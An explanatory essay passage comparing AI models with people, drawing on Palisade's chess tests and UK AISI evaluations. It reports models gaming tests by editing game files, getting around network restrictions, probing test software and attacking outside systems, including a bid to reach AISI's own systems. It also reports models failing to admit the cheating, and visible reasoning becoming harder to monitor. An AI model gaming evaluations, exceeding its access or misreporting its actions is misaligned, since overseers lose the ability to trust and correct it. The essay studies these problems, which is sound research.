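Suppose, as an invented example, that training rewarded a model only for beating Stockfish, and that the model never won by playing but won 1% of its attempts by editing the file. An edited win would earn the same reward as a legitimate one. Since the edited games would be the only wins, they would receive all the rewards, and training would make editing more likely.

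But Palisade tested finished models, and outsiders don't know what their training rewarded. Reasoning models generally go through more reinforcement learning than the others, so the difference between the two groups is evidence that reward made cheating more likely, but only weak evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

People cheat at board games, for example by moving pieces while their opponent isn't looking, and the human writing that language models are trained on contains many descriptions of cheating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only a hint to cheat, which suggests that they had already learned the idea too. Tampering with the files is therefore more like human behaviour than the ring attack on KataGo is.

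Newer models cheat as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or got around network restrictions, and others probed the software that ran the test or attacked unrelated systems. AISI found these cases with an automated monitor that may have missed some, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

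More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that cheating depends more on how developers train and align a model than on how capable it is. If so, not every strong problem-solver would end up cheating, and different training could reduce cheating.

### Mistakes that people might not make

A setup error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert.

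Tseng and colleagues proposed testing Go programs by asking whether a person of ordinary skill would reliably do better at the point where the program goes wrong. The model might well fail that test here, since most people would probably suspect that the task was broken and say so. But a determined hacker might carry on as the model did, and AISI didn't give people the same task. This is also a single incident, whereas researchers beat KataGo with rings in thousands of games.

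AISI has better measurements of how models respond when asked whether they cheated. Less than half the time, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong. People often deny cheating too, usually because they don't want to be caught, but AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. If AISI is right, the models failed to recognise or report something they had just done, which would be an odd mistake for a person to make so often.

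Some models worked out in their written reasoning whether an action would count as cheating, and then did it anyway. People do this too, and we usually explain it by temptation or fear of failing, but nobody has shown that anything similar caused the models' behavior.

### Reasoning that stays off the page

Developers let a model write out its working before it answers, but this text may not always explain how the model reached its answer. It can drift away from ordinary writing, as it did when R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and it can also disappear. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties people rely on to oversee models are weakening, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

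OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) puts the limit for the models AISI had tested before at about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

People also do sums in their heads, so leaving out the working is not in itself inhuman. But few people could do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without writing anything down. Either GPT-6 Astra can hold far more intermediate results in memory than a person can, or it uses a different method to reach the answer.

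A model's answer alone doesn't show which method it used. A model that answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24 may have added 340 and 68, as many people would, or it may have combined an estimate of about 400 with the fact that 7 × 4 ends in 8. A researcher would have to look inside the network to find out, much as Jenner and colleagues did when they altered a chess network's activations to test whether it looked ahead.

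Strange text doesn't prove that the thinking behind it is strange. DeepSeek's small model did about as well at mathematics when a reward kept it to one language, so mixing languages seems to have changed mostly its prose.

There are also mundane reasons for models to write less. OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, linked the decline in written reasoning to the models' design, training methods and computing costs, as well as their growing ability. OpenAI had earlier found that a fairly small model that writes a lot can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. Written steps and internal computation can therefore partly replace each other, and a company that answers millions of requests saves money by keeping the text short.

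Readable reasoning isn't proof of human-like thinking, because a model can write a sensible explanation while something else determines what it does. In AISI's cheating tests, some models wrote almost nothing about the step that the monitor flagged. One way to check whether the written reasoning affects the answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If replacing an odd passage with a plain-English version leads to the same answers just as reliably, only the wording was odd.

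### The results people get to see

Observers of AlphaGo saw all five of its games against Lee Sedol, but observers of language models mostly see what the companies choose to release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single internal model. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof.

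Even if every manuscript solved a different problem, the model failed on more than four out of five. Those failures could be better evidence than the successes of whether the model resembles human mathematicians. If it solved problems that had defeated experts for decades but failed on some that a good graduate student could do, its abilities would be as uneven as KataGo's with rings. If it failed mainly on the problems that mathematicians also consider hardest, its limits would look much more like theirs.

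Outsiders also can't tell which part of training a new idea came from. The model that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was not public, and it had presumably gone through both pretraining on text and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Anthropic could investigate by giving the first half of the proof to a version of the model from before reinforcement learning and measuring how likely that version was to write the signed sum next. This probability would be the closest equivalent to the 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37, and it would show how far reinforcement learning had taken the model beyond what it learned from people.
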